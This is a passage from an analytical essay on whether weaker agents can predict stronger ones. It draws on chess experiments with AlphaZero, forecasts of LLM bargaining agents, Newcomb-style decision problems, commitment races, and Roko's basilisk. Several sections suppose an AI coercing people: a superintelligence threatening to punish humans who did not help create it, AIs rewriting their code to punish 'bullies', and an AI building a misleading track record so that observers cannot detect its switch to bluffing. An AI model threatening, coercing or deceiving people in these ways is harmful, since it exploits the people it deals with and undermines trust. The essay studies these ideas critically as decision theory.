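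| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the grandmasters improved from 13 of 52 positions (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Of the 13 concepts, performance improved on eight, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. The second set of positions might have been easier, or the first might have led the grandmasters to look for stranger moves in general. No comparison group of grandmasters studied unrelated positions.

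The researchers did make that comparison with a program, an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test positions for a concept. It learned to match the finished program's choices much faster from examples of that concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. So a weaker player can learn something specific about a stronger one from the right examples.

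This responds to what AlphaZero really does, since different choices by AlphaZero would have produced different examples. But a grandmaster can also match AlphaZero by finding the best move, without knowing anything about the program. In one position, the grandmaster brought out a bishop with a natural move. AlphaZero moved the bishop further to provoke a pawn advance, which weakened the black king enough for White to sacrifice the queen later. Once someone points out the idea, a grandmaster can check on the board that the sacrifice works.

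A threatener's reason for punishing is harder to check this way because it depends on what people could tell beforehand, which can't be seen from the situation after a refusal. The grandmasters' scores measure how well they predict moves, but nobody tested whether they could predict a policy such as punishing refusals.

### Forecasting language models from past games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling*, come closer to measuring discrimination because they asked how much a forecaster gains by watching a particular agent. In a student competition in December 2025, 34 teams built the agents to bargain on their behalf. All ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or the smaller Flash-Lite, but their instructions and added rules differed. The data cover 91 agents and 4,921 games.

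In the bargaining game, two agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and delay makes the money worth less. In the negotiation game, they haggle over the price of an object whose value to each of them may be private. They send each other written messages along with their offers. The forecaster's main task was to predict whether an agent would accept the current offer.

The forecaster combined three parts:

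1. A small language model with one to two billion parameters read the game so far. The researchers ignored its answer and recorded the activity inside its network.
2. They added the numbers from the game, such as the current offer and the round, and a summary of the messages.
3. A statistical model compared all this with up to 3,000 decisions by 13 other AI agents and with the target agent's own decisions in up to 16 earlier games.

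The score is the chance that the forecaster rates a randomly chosen accepted offer as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen rejected one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The table gives the best result with a small language model, and the result when the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Flash the same 16 games and asked it for a prediction.

| | Small model, no earlier games | Small model, 16 earlier games | Gemini asked directly, 16 earlier games |
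|---|---|---|---|
| **Bargaining** | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| **Negotiation** | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The small models therefore helped to predict agents built on a much more capable model, and predicted them better than that model did when asked directly. Most of the forecaster's performance came from the statistics, since it still scored 0.79 in bargaining and 0.80 in negotiation without any small language model.

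If the forecaster's ratings of accepted and rejected offers follow two bell curves of equal width, a score of 0.83 means it could predict acceptance for 75% of the offers that agents accept and only 25% of those they reject. That 50-point gap seems more than enough for the threat model, which needed about 4.5 points when q was 0.5 and punishing lost the threatener a tenth of what it gained from compliance.

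But most of this gap comes from differences between offers. Nearly any agent is more likely to accept half of the money than a tenth of it, so a forecaster who knows only this can score well without telling agents apart. Discrimination means distinguishing an agent who would accept a given offer from one who would reject the same offer.

Watching the target agent play sixteen games raised the forecaster's score by about 16 points in bargaining but only about 4 in negotiation. In another test, the researchers removed the label that showed which earlier decisions belonged to the target agent, and the score of one version of the forecaster fell by 5 points in bargaining and 1 in negotiation. So the forecaster detected something about individual agents, though how much depended heavily on the game.

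Refusing a poor offer is also a little like carrying out a threat. An agent that refuses in the last round of bargaining gets nothing, so it is better off accepting almost any offer. But if the other side knows the agent would refuse a poor offer anyway, the agent can expect a better one. The scores combine these refusals with ordinary ones, such as refusing in an early round in the hope of more, and do not measure whether the forecaster could recognise an agent that only pretended it would refuse.

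A second study, *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* by Za, Panos and Čuhel, covers more kinds of game and analyses more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading models. Their method used a model's choices in five to ten scenarios to forecast its behaviour in others, with an average R² (the share of variation the forecasts account for) of 0.51. At that value, the typical error is 30% smaller than from always guessing the average. At the highest R² they report, 0.70, it is 45% smaller.

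The result shows that a few observations can reveal facts that a description would miss. When the researchers instructed models to be rational, some model families changed their behaviour in one direction and others in the opposite direction. Someone who knew only that a model had this instruction could not have predicted the direction of the change. However, the researchers' forecaster is a statistical method, so the result does not show what a less capable player could do with the same ten scenarios.

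### Expecting another model to think alike

A model might not need such observations if it could rely on others to reason as it does. Za and colleagues found that models cooperate with copies of themselves because they infer that the copy's choice will match their own. The models cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with theirs. Superrationality rests on the same reasoning, which works only if the choices really are correlated.

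Tim Chan, whose research note *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025) concerns agents that influence each other without contact, raised this problem in a comment on someone else's finding that language models are inclined towards superrational cooperation. Chan replied that cooperation between different models requires additional, possibly quite advanced, capabilities. A model that simply expects others to reason as it does may cooperate with one that exploits it. Chan cited some evidence that OpenAI's GPT-5 was vulnerable to this, but thought superrational reasoning did at least seem to stop some models from defecting against identical copies.

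Such a model has a high p and an equally high q, so its partners do better by defecting.

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) fits this account. It compared 25 models in ten games, including several versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and had 16 of them play each other. Most cooperated with other models no more often than with copies of themselves. They may have been unable to tell which of the others would cooperate, or they may have judged correctly that many would not.

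The same study paired models with fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Because the opponent's real strategy varied, this test does separate the effect of its behaviour from the effect of its reputation. Some models cooperated much more with an opponent that reciprocated, while others defected whatever the opponent did. But here the more capable player was predicting the simpler one, and it could see the results of its choices over repeated rounds.

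### From small gaps in ability to very large ones

The results with small language models suggest that a weaker agent can sometimes predict a much stronger one, since even a crude forecaster can do well with enough records. A person facing a future superintelligence would lack those records. She could study earlier AI systems, as the forecaster studied 13 other agents, which alone gave it a score of 0.81 in negotiation. But a forecaster with no earlier games from a new agent has to treat that agent as typical, apart from what it reveals during the current game. If she does the same with the superintelligence, she has only a base rate, and her p equals her q.

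The woman with the $10,000 is in nearly the same position as Barak and Costa-Gomes's students. She has heard that her opponent is very capable but has never seen it play. The experiment suggests that hearing this can be enough to change what people do, whether or not the opponent is as capable as they think.

Records are also less useful if the stronger agent has a reason to mislead. The students who built the bargaining agents wanted to win money from other agents, and gained nothing by confusing a forecaster who would read the logs later. A superintelligence might expect people to study its record. Suppose it carries out 16 small threats, losing 1 each time, and then makes a large threat that it would lose 50 by carrying out. An AI that would carry out the large threat and one that would not can have the same perfect record, because both benefit from the reputation. The record then raises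 p and q equally, and no one can detect the switch to bluffing until someone refuses the large demand.

The chess results may not extend to a larger gap in ability either. Schut and colleagues chose players in the top 0.004% of those with international rankings, partly because such players might just be able to understand AlphaZero's ideas. Even they missed more than half of its moves after studying its solutions. An ordinary club player might learn less from the same positions, and a superintelligence might have ideas that no person could learn from examples. But a threatener only chooses whether to punish, while a chess player chooses among dozens of moves. The threatener's choice could therefore be easier to predict, even if it is far more capable, provided that the weaker agent has some evidence that depends on that choice.

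None of these experiments kept the forecaster and the game the same while making the opponent steadily more capable, so their results provide no trend to extrapolate to a superintelligence. A direct test would do this with threats, and would vary whether opponents would carry them out while keeping the opponents' descriptions the same. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in compliance from 50% to 54.5%, researchers would need about 1,900 people facing opponents who would punish and as many facing opponents who would bluff. With 72 people, as in the guessing game, split evenly between the two groups, they would have that chance only if the gap were at least about 30 percentage points.

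## When the stronger agent can predict the weaker one

In the usual form of Newcomb's problem, the predictor has far more computing power than the player. Gary Drescher proposed a version in which the player has more. The player is an updateless program that can simulate the predictor completely. The predictor, which cannot simulate the player, relies on a general understanding of how the player makes decisions and how much computing power the player has.

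Before choosing, the player runs its simulation and learns the forecast. It then treats the forecast as settled and takes both boxes, because that pays $1,000 more whatever the forecast was. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything, so it leaves the box empty, and the player gets $1,000.

A program that always took only the opaque box would get $1,000,000 from the same predictor, even if it could compute nothing else. The more powerful player gets $999,000 less because it works out the forecast before deciding.

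This problem is usually called "agent simulates predictor". LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists eight posts about it, including one from 2011 by Vladimir Slepnev, who turned Drescher's description into a precise mathematical problem.

### Choosing by searching for proofs

To make the problem precise, we need to specify exactly how the player chooses. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes one method for updateless agents. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best, it looks for a proof that one of its policies leads to that outcome, and it adopts the first policy for which it finds such a proof. In Newcomb's problem, it first tries to prove that one of its choices pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0.

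The method can give wrong results for other programs. Suppose a program can only output "low". A proof system can prove that the program does not output "high". In logic, a false assumption implies everything, so the system can also prove that if the program outputs "high", it gets the best possible outcome.

Soares and Fallenstein cite a result by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen that the method avoids this mistake when an agent applies it to itself. If the agent could prove that it would reject some policy, it could also prove that the policy leads to the best outcome. It would then adopt the policy, which contradicts the first proof. So if the proof system is consistent, the agent can't prove that it would reject any given policy.

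### One set of axioms against another

A later pair of examples gives the player and the predictor different kinds of strength. One side uses Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough for nearly all of mathematics. ZFC can prove that PA is sound, but by Löb's theorem PA cannot prove its own soundness, and it cannot prove ZFC's either.

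The predictor also searches for proofs. It fills the opaque box if the first proof it finds about the player's choice shows that the player takes one box. Otherwise, including when it finds no proof, it leaves the box empty.

Both examples rely on a lemma about programs that stop within a known time. Let A be a program that outputs either 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that A stops within N steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that

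A outputs 1 if and only if PA proves that A outputs 1.

ZFC proves that PA is sound, so if PA proves that A outputs 1, then A does output 1. Conversely, if A outputs 1, PA has a proof that lists every step of the run. When N is a trillion, this proof has at least a trillion lines. But a ZFC proof only has to show that the PA proof exists, which requires little more than writing down N in 40 binary digits.

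In one example, the player searches ZFC proofs up to a large limit N, and the predictor searches all PA proofs with no limit. (This is an idealisation, since a search without limit would never end if it found nothing.)

1. The player's own search has a limit, so the lemma applies to the player. ZFC has a short proof that the predictor will forecast its choice correctly.
2. The player can therefore prove that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and that taking both pays $1,000.
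3. It finds no proof that either choice pays $1,001,000. It would act on such a proof, and the result would contradict step 2.
4. It takes one box. PA can prove this by writing out the player's run, so the predictor fills the box.

The other example swaps the two searches. The player now searches all PA proofs, and the predictor searches ZFC proofs up to the limit.

1. The predictor's search has a limit, so PA can establish the forecast by writing out the predictor's run.
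2. If the box is full, the player proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and takes both.
3. If the box is empty, the player proves that taking both pays $1,000, finds no proof of anything better, and takes both.
4. ZFC can prove all this briefly. The predictor therefore finds a proof that the player takes both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.

### Computing power and axioms

The two players choose by the same method, but one gets $1,000,000 and the other gets $1,000. The first player has stronger axioms, which let it trust a calculation it could never carry out, so it knows the forecast will be right without knowing what the forecast is. The second has more computing power and finds out what the forecast is. Its own choice then seems to make no difference to what is in the box.

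Both kinds of strength change between the examples, so the weaker axioms might be the cause. The player that uses PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. It therefore has no proof that the predictor is reliable, and it may be right not to rely on the forecast.

But stronger axioms would not help the player. Suppose the player searches all ZFC proofs and the predictor searches PA proofs up to a limit, so the player has both stronger axioms and a longer search. It can still prove what the forecast will be by tracing the predictor's computation, and it still takes both boxes whatever the forecast is. PA proves nothing false about the player, so the predictor never finds a proof that the player takes one box, and it leaves the box empty.

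| Player searches | Predictor searches | Player takes | Player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZFC, up to a limit | PA, without limit | One box | $1,000,000 |
| PA, without limit | ZFC, up to a limit | Both boxes | $1,000 |
| ZFC, without limit | PA, up to a limit | Both boxes | $1,000 |

The outcome depends on the two sides' relative computing power, not the absolute amount. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles*, which credits the idea to Jessica Taylor, repeats the first two examples with imaginary machines with infinite computing power. The less powerful side has an oracle that can tell whether any ordinary program ever stops. The more powerful side has one that can tell the same about programs that use the first oracle. The player again takes one box when it has the better axioms and the weaker oracle, and takes both boxes when the axioms and oracles are swapped.

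In Drescher's problem, the predictor's forecast depends on the player's program. Some readers think the problem is unfair, and one compared the predictor to a rock because the forecast does not depend on what the player decides. But if someone replaced the player with a program whose first line was an instruction to take one box, the predictor would prove this and fill the box. Although the predictor is the weaker agent, it correctly expects one box from the simple program and both boxes from the powerful one.

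Another objection is that such a powerful player could do the opposite of the forecast, so we cannot assume the forecast is correct. This is the diagonal argument again, and doing the opposite would make the player poorer still. A sound predictor cannot prove anything about a player who always does the opposite, so it leaves the box empty. An empty box implies that the player will take both boxes, so the player takes only the empty one and gets nothing.

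### Choosing a policy before thinking further

If knowing the forecast is harmful, the player could choose its policy before working it out. Updateless agents already choose their policy before they observe anything.

Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI that must pay a blackmailer $100 million or lose at least $150 million. If it decides after the threat arrives, it pays. If it has already adopted a policy of refusing, a cautious blackmailer who can predict this never makes the threat.

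In Drescher's problem this is not enough, because the player learns the forecast by calculating it rather than observing it. A player that searches every proof before adopting a rule will already have found the forecast. It has to choose a rule early in its reasoning, when it knows there is a predictor but has not worked out what the predictor does.

Suppose the player can run 10²⁰ steps and the predictor 10¹². The player uses its first million steps to choose a policy of taking one box, whatever it calculates later. The predictor can repeat those steps and check that nothing in the rest of the program overturns the choice, so it fills the box. The player can then use its remaining steps for anything else, including a full simulation of the predictor, without losing the money.

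The player loses money by acting on the forecast, not by knowing it. A reader of Slepnev's post asked whether the player could prove that relying on long proofs would earn it only $1,000. It can, but the method described above would still act on the first suitable proof it found, however long. Slepnev replied that he would like a decision theory that avoided this automatically, and that his own formal version did not.

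Nobody has a general rule for how long the early stage should last. A player that stops after a hundred steps may not have noticed the predictor and may settle on a foolish policy. One that continues for 10¹⁵ steps may already have worked out the forecast, and a predictor limited to 10¹² steps could not repeat the player's reasoning. The right length depends on the predictor's limits, which the player may not be able to discover without thinking about the predictor in detail.

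In January 2011 Wei Dai proposed a revision of his updateless theory to handle agents that simulate others unintentionally. When he republished the proposal in *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, he wrote that he was no longer very happy with it.

### Slepnev's number game

Slepnev also invented a game that gives the weaker agent a more obvious advantage. As Soares and Fallenstein describe it, a human and an updateless agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely, while the human knows only that the agent is a very powerful predictor.

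She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. She writes 9 and gets $9, and the agent gets $1. (Writing 10 would be a mistake. The agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.)

Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm the agent that has it. They suggest that the human's inability to predict the agent almost gives her the advantage of moving first.

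She can have this advantage even if the agent sometimes mispredicts her. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* considers a smaller version in which each player writes 1 or 2 and the total must not exceed 3. Writing 1 always pays $1. Writing 2 pays $2 if the opponent predicts it and writes 1, and nothing otherwise, so it is better on average against any opponent that predicts correctly more than half the time. In the original game, suppose the agent writes 1 when it correctly predicts her 9, and 5 when it doesn't. Writing 9 then beats a safe 5 on average if the agent is right more than 5/9 of the time (about 56%).

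Readers of this variant pointed out that it resembles Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. One added that a rock on the accelerator would beat any intelligent driver. Another replied that a rock cannot win anything because it has no preferences. A human has preferences, and she could lose $5 by writing 9 if she is wrong about the agent.

A third reader noticed that the human also predicts the agent perfectly, even though she cannot simulate it. She knows it will work out her number and write the best reply, so once she has chosen 9, she can find its number by subtraction. This seems to be a clear case of a weaker mind predicting a far more intelligent one, but her prediction depends entirely on the agent always writing the best reply, as she assumes.

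Suppose the agent could have either of two policies. A yielding agent writes the best reply to whatever the human writes. A firm agent writes 5 if she writes more than 5, so that neither of them gets anything. A human who expects firmness writes 5, and one who expects the agent to yield writes 9. Let p be the probability that she expects firmness from a firm agent, and q the probability that she expects it from a yielding one. A firm agent gets 5p on average, and a yielding agent gets 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q. Firmness is therefore better for the agent only if

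4(p − q) > 1 − p.

This is the condition for carrying out a threat when compliance is worth 4 and punishment loses 1. A firm agent in effect threatens to destroy the money unless the human accepts an equal split.

In Slepnev's story, the human knows only that the agent is a powerful predictor, which is equally true of firm and yielding agents. Her p therefore equals her q, and the agent does best by yielding. If she could tell the two kinds of agent apart, the agent would do better by being firm, and she would get $5 instead of $9. When q is 0.5, this happens once p exceeds 0.6. So being unable to read the stronger agent can benefit her, much as Schelling's threatener gains nothing from a threat that doesn't reach its target.

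This advantage exists only if the stronger agent has to follow the rules. If it can take all $10 by force, it doesn't need to predict what she will write.

### Commitment races

In the number game, the human benefits from settling on 9 without first asking how the agent might respond. If both players reason this way, both write 9 and get nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI researcher, describes the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem*.

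He considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how a situation arose. Such an agent will make a threat if it expects the victim to give in. It will also give in to a credible threat, unless doing so would invite too many further threats. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first can therefore control much of what the other does. In Chicken, for example, a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel can force the other to swerve.

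"First" here refers to the order of the agents' reasoning, not the dates on which they act. Kokotajlo imagines each agent learning about the others as it reasons and giving in to whatever commitments it has learned of so far. Suppose an agent in 2030 works out that an AI in 2050 will have committed to demanding 9 of every 10 dollars, and suppose the AI will make this commitment without considering the 2030 agent at all. The AI then comes first, although it acts twenty years later.

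This is why computing power can be a handicap. An agent that can simulate others easily is likely to learn of their commitments early in its reasoning, before it has made any of its own. But it can choose not to simulate them. One reader of Kokotajlo's post suggested that a driver in Chicken could put on a blindfold, so that the other driver would gain nothing by throwing out the steering wheel. Kokotajlo replied that a blindfold blocks information in only one direction, since the other driver can still see it and respond to it. In a pair of unequal agents, the weaker one usually cannot prevent the stronger one from simulating it.

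Kokotajlo mainly worries that the race gives agents a reason to commit before thinking. An agent that reasons for longer will understand the situation better, but it may also discover that another agent has made a commitment, and give in to it. He compares this to the centipede game, since all the agents would benefit if everyone kept learning, but each can gain by stopping before the others. He adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once.

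In his example, two advanced AIs think about bargaining for a while and then change their own code so that they will resist and heavily punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution would give, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. When they meet years later, their code makes each treat the other as a bully.

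The two solutions can differ even in a simple case. Suppose two AIs are dividing $10, but the second can use at most $5. The Nash solution gives them $5 each, because that split maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution divides the money in proportion to the most each could use, so it gives them about $6.67 and $3.33. If the first AI insists on $6.67 and the second on $5, their demands exceed the total by $1.67, even though each demand is fair under one of the two solutions.

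The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar collision in 1984. A man on a desert island has a bomb and always carries out his threats, so he can force his only companion to work for him. The companion frees himself by becoming someone who always ignores threats, and makes this obvious. Then the man with the bomb forgets this for a moment and threatens to blow up the island unless he gets a coconut. Both keep to their policies and die. Parfit thought it was rational for the companion to become someone who ignores threats, but still irrational for him to ignore this one.

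Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might make foolish commitments, because they are under pressure to commit while they are still thinking, when they may lack the insight that would have stopped them. An AI could also bind itself more easily than a person can, by changing its code, and it might have less reason to fear retaliation or a bad reputation. But he holds these claims weakly and is not certain that commitment races are a serious problem.

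### Accepting unfair demands some of the time

Yudkowsky replied that commitment races happen only between agents that behave foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. He considers a game in which two players have $10 to divide. One demands a share, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. He regards $5 as fair, so if someone demands $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6.

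If he accepted with a probability of exactly 5/6, a demand for $6 would earn 6 × 5/6 = $5 on average, the same as a fair demand. With a slightly lower probability, it would earn less. In general, he would accept a demand for d dollars with a probability just under 5/d. The table rounds these probabilities down to whole percentages.

| Demand | Probability of accepting | Demander's average | Responder's average |
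|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

A demander who knows the rule has no reason to ask for more than $5. Committing to $9 earlier does not help, because the probability of acceptance stays the same. In Slepnev's game, an agent with this rule would write 1 in reply to the human's 9 only 55% of the time. She would average $4.95 by writing 9, which is less than the $5 she would get by writing 5.

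The rule also limits the damage when two agents honestly disagree about what is fair. If one believes that $6 is fair, a responder who always refused would leave both with nothing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, they still reach an agreement in 83% of cases.

Yudkowsky's rule also requires less insight from the demander than outright refusal does. Against a demand for $9, an agent that always refuses gives up $1 compared with yielding, while one that follows the rule gives up an average of $0.45. When q is 0.5, the rule therefore beats yielding once p exceeds about 55%, while outright refusal does so only above 60%. But if p equals q, yielding is still better, because the rule deters only demanders who can tell that the responder is following it.

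Kokotajlo largely agreed that agents who deserve to be called rational would handle such cases well. He said this was why he had limited his argument to agents that look only at consequences. He was less confident about the AIs people will actually build, which might adopt the simpler textbook accounts of rationality, or pick up bad habits early and make lasting commitments before outgrowing them.

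Wei Dai was less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. He had been thinking about the problem on and off since 2009, and found that others who worked on it got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky had explained what he would do in one game, but Dai did not know how to turn this into a decision theory, even an informal one. Yudkowsky accepted that there was a structural problem he could not solve. He had meant to describe properties a solution should have.

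In the $10 game, both players value money equally, so an equal split is the obvious standard. When one AI can use only $5, the rule does not specify whether to reduce the chance of acceptance for demands above $5 or above $6.67. A general theory would have to set this threshold for every game, including games where the players disagree about what the options are.

Others in the discussion argued that the opponent might not adapt to the rule. It could have its own rule, which checks what the responder considers fair and punishes any standard different from its own. Each side would then be trying to make the other adapt, with no reason to adapt itself. Yudkowsky expected sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid such contests, and said that an opponent foolish enough to insist on $9 would do badly. His critics replied that the responder does badly too. If nothing could have changed the demand,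 a responder who accepts it 55% of the time gets $0.55 on average, instead of the $1 it would get by always accepting.

An agent might even have good reasons to make such a demand. If it believes, before learning about anyone in particular, that enough others will simulate it and give in, it should be stubborn. The number needed depends on how severely the rest respond. Suppose a share s of opponents always give in to a demand for $9 and the others accept it 55% of the time. The demand earns an average of 9s + 4.95(1 − s) dollars, which is more than $5 if s is above about 1.2%, so even a small share of agents who always give in would make it worthwhile to demand $9 from everyone.

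Responders could reduce the temptation by refusing more often. If they accepted a demand for $9 only 40% of the time, making it would pay only if more than about 26% of opponents always gave in. But refusing more often also wastes more money when the other side has made an honest mistake about what is fair or committed to its demand in ignorance.

### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) proposes a different way to limit the damage (ASI is artificial superintelligence). It argues that an agent has to commit before it reads the other side's commitment by simulating it, not within a set number of seconds or years. A superintelligence can therefore think about bargaining in general for as long as it likes, choose a moderate demand, commit to it, and only then look at what the other side has done.

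Two moderate demands might still add up to more than the whole, so the commitments should include a measured response. In the post's example, each side commits to taking 51% of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%.

The two sides begin with 50% each, and each destroys one point of the other's share, leaving both with 49%. Both are now two points short of 51%, so each destroys another point, which widens the shortfall and leads to further losses. The process settles at 47% each, since 49 − 0.5 × (51 − 47) = 47. An overlap of two points wastes 6% of the pie, whereas strict commitments might have destroyed all of it.

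The penalty for falling short is meant to discourage larger demands. Without it, someone could demand 70%, hoping to meet an opponent who asks for only 30%. If the opponent asked for more, the demander would still get 49%, so the attempt would carry no risk.

The author gave the idea a 75% chance of working, then three days later described what might be a fatal flaw. One difficulty was that an agent thinking about bargaining in general might accidentally imagine the other side accurately, and so learn of its commitment too soon.

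A policy of refusing all unfair demands may fail if agents have a reason to exempt opponents who fixed their demands before they could have known about the exemption. Accepting $1 from such an opponent is better than getting nothing, and the exemption seems unable to encourage unfair demands because it covers only opponents who did not know of it. But if agents in general have a reason to make this exemption, an opponent can win by committing early and in ignorance, which restarts the race to commit first.

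A commenter on the post argued that agents should refuse these opponents too. An unfair demand comes from whoever decided to make it, even if that agent has since made itself unable to change. If refusals are common, fewer agents will lock themselves into unfair demands, including agents that try to hide where they came from.

This works only if the refusals affect agents that made their demands without being able to simulate the agent who refuses. The author at first thought this was impossible. He later suggested that a complex mind might use simpler algorithms to make its decisions, and that a much simpler mind could imagine and respond to some of those algorithms.

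The human in Slepnev's game imagined such an algorithm when she assumed that the agent would write the best reply. Yudkowsky's rule is another, and it is barely longer. A superintelligence could use either, and a person can easily work out how each would reply to a 9. To choose well between 9 and 5, the human needs evidence of which one the superintelligence uses, and its ability to predict her is not evidence for either.

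## Threats by a superintelligence against humans

The woman with the $10,000 has to decide before the AI exists, and nothing she can observe depends on what it will decide. In 2014 Yudkowsky argued that an AI in this position would gain nothing by punishing her. Most objections to his argument, and most replies to them, come from LessWrong discussions.

Some readers find the subject distressing, and arguments against the threat do not always help. In *Worrying less about acausal extortion* (2023), Raemon suspects that many of them are in a loop of anxiety that further explanation prolongs. Raemon recommends sleep, exercise, time with friends and therapy, and a psychiatrist if the thoughts are intrusive and persistent. One reader adds that the therapist doesn't need to understand acausal trade.

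### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky started with the objection made by most of Roko's first readers, that punishing past choices would only waste the AI's resources. He did not think this objection was enough, because it relies on causal decision theory. Many people doubt that rational players must always defect in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and most of their reasons also count against this objection.

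His main argument therefore concerns what people can know about the AI:

1. Carrying out a threat costs the AI something.
2. The AI would rather have people believe the threat than carry it out. Ideally, everyone believes it and the AI has no policy of punishing anyone.
3. A human cannot tell an AI that would punish her from one that is bluffing.
4. People therefore help equally often under either policy, so the AI gains nothing by carrying out the threat.

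The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which amounts to saying that p equals q. If p equals q, bluffing is the better policy whenever anyone might refuse. Alignment Forum's page on Roko's basilisk similarly says that following through on the threat would require a large amount of shared information and trust between the two agents, which does not appear to exist.

Yudkowsky said he knew of other obstacles but would not describe them, in case somebody found a flaw in the ones he had published. Nobody else can assess the ones he withheld, so the case depends on the published ones.

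In a later discussion, a LessWrong commenter made the third premise more demanding. The person's choice must depend on whether the AI would follow through, and the AI must be confident of that dependence. Suppose a man would comply with an AI that meant its threat and refuse one that was bluffing. The AI thinks there is only a 1% chance that he can tell the difference, and otherwise expects him to refuse. Using the earlier figures of 100 gained if he complies and 10 lost if the AI punishes him, it expects a sincere threat to yield 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 10 = −8.9. Bluffing yields 0, so it bluffs.

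A superintelligence that predicts people well would rarely underestimate or overestimate what a frightened person knows. The commenter thinks that a person would have to do something like mathematics, or work through a specific AI design, before her choice could depend on the AI's policy. Her analysis would have to include how the AI models her and what it knows about her ability to see through a bluff. Someone who has only worried about the idea has done none of this, and the AI would know that.

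### When punishment costs almost nothing

A reader of *Worrying less about acausal extortion* asked why the AI could not reason that punishing people makes them slightly more likely to cooperate. If their cooperation helps to bring the AI into existence, even a slight increase might justify the resources used for punishment. This is correct if the increase is real, because the required gap between p and q shrinks as punishment takes fewer resources.

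An invented example shows how small the gap could be. Suppose an extra trillion dollars would bring the AI into existence a year sooner, and every dollar contributes equally. The woman's $10,000 would bring it forward by about a third of a second, so her help is worth a third of a second of everything the AI can do. Suppose also that punishing her would take up a small share of its resources for a year. If q is 0.5, the required gaps are:

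| Share of the AI's resources | Cost of punishing, relative to the gain | Required gap between p and q |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.1 | 4.5 percentage points |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 10⁻³² | 10⁻²⁴ | 5 × 10⁻²⁵ |

Even the last row may overstate the resources needed for punishment. Raemon imagines a mind that runs on the energy of 100 billion stars. If each star is as bright as the Sun and punishing one person takes 100 watts, the punishment would use about 3 × 10⁻³⁶ of the mind's energy. The energy used to punish her would then be worth about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ times as much as her help.

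These figures help to explain an exchange that the same LessWrong commenter recalled. Someone had argued that an AI might follow through even if the probability that punishing him was worthwhile was small, and asked whether it could really push that probability below something like 1 in 10²⁴. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author on functional decision theory, reportedly answered "Flatly: yes." The commenter's explanation was that a superintelligence would know that the person could not know what it would do.

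If punishment can use as few resources as in the example, a gap of 10⁻²⁴ would be more than enough to make the threat worth carrying out. The dispute is therefore about whether the gap is zero or just very small. No experiment could settle this, because having the usual 80% chance of detecting a gap of 10⁻²⁴ when about half of people comply would require roughly 4 × 10⁴⁸ people in each group.

A person's uncertainty about being punished creates no gap if she would be just as uncertain whatever the AI's policy was. This holds even if it seems overconfident to claim that anything is less likely than 1 in 10²⁴. An unknown influence could also make her slightly more likely to help a harmless AI, so anyone who claims a small positive gap needs a reason to expect it to be positive rather than negative.

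This reply has a weakness, because a superintelligence might discover a small positive gap that no human suspected. The gap would have to come from logical dependence, since no signal from the AI's decision can reach her before she chooses. Soares may be right, but nobody can derive his answer, because there is no accepted way to measure that dependence between two different minds.

Punishing someone would use energy, and it might also provoke other superintelligences. According to Alignment Forum, Yudkowsky argues that sane agents should strongly oppose anyone who threatens to bring about the reverse of what others value, because they would not want such tactics to become a normal part of negotiation. He was writing about commitment races, not threats to humans. Suppose punishing the woman carried a one-in-a-million risk that another superintelligence would take a millionth of the AI's resources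 for a billion years. The expected loss would equal almost nine hours' use of all the AI's resources, or about 100,000 times the value of her help. This assumes that other superintelligences would find out and object on behalf of a human, which is far from certain.

The AI could save resources by punishing only one refusal in a thousand, just as Schelling's threatener uses the smallest chance of punishment that still works. But such a policy is closer to a bluff, so it should be harder to distinguish from one. If the gap between p and q also shrinks by a factor of a thousand, the threat is no more worthwhile than a threat to punish every refusal.

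### Links to an AI that does not exist yet

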